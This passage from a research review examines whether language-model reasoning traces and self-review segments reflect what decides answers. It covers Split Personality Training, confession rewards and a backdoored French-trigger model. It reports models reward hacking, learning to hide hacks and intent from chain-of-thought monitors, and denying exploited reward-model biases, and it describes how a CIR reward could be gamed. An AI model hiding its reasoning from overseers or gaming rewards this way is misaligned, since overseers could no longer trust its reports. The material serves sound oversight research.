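Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short hardly affected the answer. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

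On geometry problems, the traces began to include concrete steps, such as the equations of lines. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy could improve even as the traces shrank to vague plans.

The likely reason is that the model could solve many of these puzzles without writing anything down. To check, the researchers trained a second set of models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason scored 5.3 points lower on average than those trained to answer immediately. On the other tasks, the models trained to reason scored 18 points higher.

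In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Google DeepMind's safety researchers argue that if a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, its written trace has to contain the information it needs. They call this the necessity argument, and add that it doesn't guarantee that people can understand the trace. For a solver and critic, the argument suggests that a critique is more likely to matter on problems the model can't solve without written reasoning. On easy problems, a reward for right answers gives the model no incentive to depend on the critique.

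The study used small models and puzzles, and none of the traces had marked roles. CIR also averages over the whole trace, so a short critique that changed the answer could have little effect on the score. A better measure for role segments would compare the probability of the final answer just before and just after the critic's segment.

### Two ways to make the reasoning matter

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues first tried fine-tuning the model on example traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They did this for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, then trained the model on answers as before.

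| Example traces | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Most of the gain in CIR took only 64 examples. A designer could therefore try showing a critic a few dozen traces in which a specific objection leads to a new answer.

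The researchers' other approach, which needed no examples, was to add CIR or SR to the reward for a right answer. Rewarding one usually improved the other without lowering accuracy. A model rewarded for SR might just copy the question into its trace, so they also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the scores still improved.

A model rewarded for CIR could game the reward by answering badly whenever someone cuts its trace short, which would make the later text look more important. Testing the model without any trace before and after training would help detect this, because a model that had learned the trick would do worse after training.

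### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Rewarding or penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less honest. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacks* (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

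Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model. The frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was cheating much less. But features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

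If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46.

In a similar run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop discussing hacking, but weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since a model can also get better at finding shortcuts in ordinary training.

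OpenAI researchers saw a similar effect in 2025. In *CoT Monitoring* (CoT means chain of thought, another name for a reasoning trace), one model monitored another's reasoning for reward hacking. This could work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model. Adding the monitor's verdict to the reward also helped at first. But *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the work, explains that models under enough training pressure learned to write reasoning that hid their intent.

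### Rewarding how a critic sounds

The same thing could plausibly happen to a critic, though neither company was training one. If a designer gives a bonus to every critic's segment that contains an objection, the model can earn the bonus by adding a minor complaint and then ignoring it. If the designer instead penalises segments that express doubt about the final answer, the model can stop writing the doubts down while still acting on them. In both cases, the segment becomes a worse guide to what decided the answer.

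The risk is smaller when the reward depends on something other than the critic's wording, such as whether the critic's verdict matches an answer key or whether a flaw it reports is real. These rewards make the criticism more accurate, but they don't make the answer depend on it. For example, a critic could learn to describe a real flaw that the solver had already decided to fix.

Rewarding persuasion gives the least reason to treat a critique as a record of what decided the answer, because the critic is rewarded for whatever sways the judge. In Kenton and colleagues' design, the judge never sees either role's private reasoning, so the reward puts no direct pressure on that reasoning to look good. The private reasoning may therefore be a better record than the argument shown to the judge, although habits learned in the argument could still carry over because the same weights produce both.

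### A separate reward for owning up

Another option is to add a segment that only reports honestly on the rest of the output. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. According to Dietz and colleagues, the model writes a confession after its main answer and is rewarded for honesty regardless of how well it did the task. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour.

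A made-up example shows why the separation matters. Suppose a model earns 1 for an answer that passes a test by cheating, and another 0.5 for an honest confession. If the model loses the point for its answer when it confesses, it gets 0.5 by confessing and 1 by keeping quiet. If it keeps that point regardless of the confession, it gets 1.5 by confessing and still gets 1 by keeping quiet.

Rewarding honest confessions doesn't discourage cheating, because the answer gets the same reward whether or not the model confesses. It also requires a grader that can tell an honest confession from a false one.

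Dietz and colleagues also point out that training the model to confess could in theory make its answers worse, because the same weights produce both the answer and the confession.

### A reviewer that is switched off during the answer

Dietz and colleagues avoid this by putting the reviewer in a separate adapter. In Split Personality Training, the original model writes its answer with the adapter switched off. The program then adds a special marker and an instruction to review the answer, and switches the adapter on. The reviewer, which they call an "honest persona", writes an assessment that ends with PASS or FAIL. The program removes the review before the conversation continues, so the reviewer can't influence any of the model's answers.

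Unlike an outside critic, the reviewer still uses the original model's weights. If the adapter stays off while the network processes the conversation again, the network reproduces the activations it had while writing the answer. These may contain information about why it wrote what it did. Sharing weights is therefore an advantage here, though sceptics see it as a weakness in a critic.

To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote tasks with two versions of the instructions, one neutral and one designed to encourage misbehaviour. It then compared the target model's responses to both and wrote reviews in the first person, as if the target model were explaining its own conduct. Because it had both responses, it could see how the instructions had changed the response, which someone reading only one could not.

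The main test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that Anthropic designed as an auditing exercise. The model had learned to exploit invented biases in a reward model, such as a preference for responses that state countries' populations, and to deny doing so. The table shows how well different reviewers separated its biased responses from clean ones.

| Reviewer | Biased responses flagged (%) | Clean responses passed (%) | Average (%) |
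|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model, without the adapter | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Adapter on for the whole conversation | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Adapter on only after the marker | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |

A version trained on the biased model's own responses also averaged 96.0%, although its training examples left out reward hacking and related topics. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported results from the best of two to four review instructions.

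The most accurate reviewer reread the whole conversation with its adapter on, which slightly changes the activations. The version that kept the original activations did worse, so the best result doesn't come from reading the activations exactly as they were when the model wrote its answer. Rereading with the adapter on may help the network pick out signs of misbehaviour, but some of those signs could be in the text itself.

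### Inside knowledge or good guessing

The ordinary Llama model flagged 46.1% of the biased responses without knowing about the invented biases, so nearly half must have looked suspicious to an outside reader. It also had no training as a reviewer. Giving it an adapter trained on the same reviews would make the comparison fairer, but Dietz and colleagues did not do this.

The written reviews are stronger evidence of inside knowledge. In one, the reviewer wrote that "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations parenthetically". None of the reviewer's training examples contained this bias, so it must have got this from the model's weights. Some reviews described a hack accurately but argued that it was legitimate and ended in PASS.

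Dietz and colleagues suspected that their reviewers also relied on shortcuts, such as guessing from the instructions that a response was probably biased. They tested this with Gemma-3-12B by swapping the instructions, pairing biased responses with neutral instructions and neutral responses with biased ones.

The swap lowered Gemma's accuracy by 9.2 points when Gemma had learned from reviews of its own responses, and by 4.5 points when it had learned from reviews of Qwen's responses and was assessing those. Gemma didn't write Qwen's responses, so it had no access to the intent behind them, and the 4.5-point drop must come from cues in the text. The researchers attribute the other 4.7 points of the larger drop to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning.

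By this estimate, shortcuts and inside knowledge matter about equally. But the subtraction is accurate only if Gemma's and Qwen's responses contain equally useful cues, and Dietz and colleagues call the estimate approximate.

The reviewer was also poor at noticing made-up statistics unless it had trained on them. The researchers suggest that a model may invent a number without representing it as false, so the reviewer has nothing to report. This is the same blind spot the sceptics describe, since a reviewer with the same weights may be able to reveal what the model knows and hides, but not what it doesn't know.

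### Right about the behaviour, wrong about the cause

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used Split Personality Training as a baseline for their method. They trained a Qwen model to reply entirely in French whenever a secret marker appeared in the prompt. They then asked it, without the marker, 100 general questions about its behaviour and sampled five responses to each.

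With the Split Personality adapter, at least one response appeared to describe the hidden behaviour for 44 of the 100 questions. On closer inspection, none of those responses mentioned French or France. A typical review reported "hidden behavioral patterns" without specifying them. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method scored 90 on the first count and 85 on the stricter one.

They call the comparison preliminary, and its setup favours their method. Their adapter learned from the same data that taught the model the hidden behaviour, whereas the Split Personality adapter learned from general examples of misconduct. The Split Personality adapter also reviews a specific answer, and when the marker was absent, that answer contained no unexpected French to report. Still, the result shows that a reviewer can learn to sound frank without revealing anything specific.

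Their own method also produced many false reports. Across eight models, one of which had no hidden behaviour, 29% of the responses described a distinctive behaviour that the model didn't have. But the true reports seem to reflect what a model has learned. When they tested the French-speaking model at different stages of training, reports of the behaviour were rare until the model had largely learned it, and then became common.

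A model may describe its behaviour correctly but be wrong about what triggers it. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that the model often made this mistake, inventing conditions such as a user greeting it in Spanish. Researchers can test that claim as easily as a critic's segment, by greeting the model in Spanish and seeing whether it replies in French.
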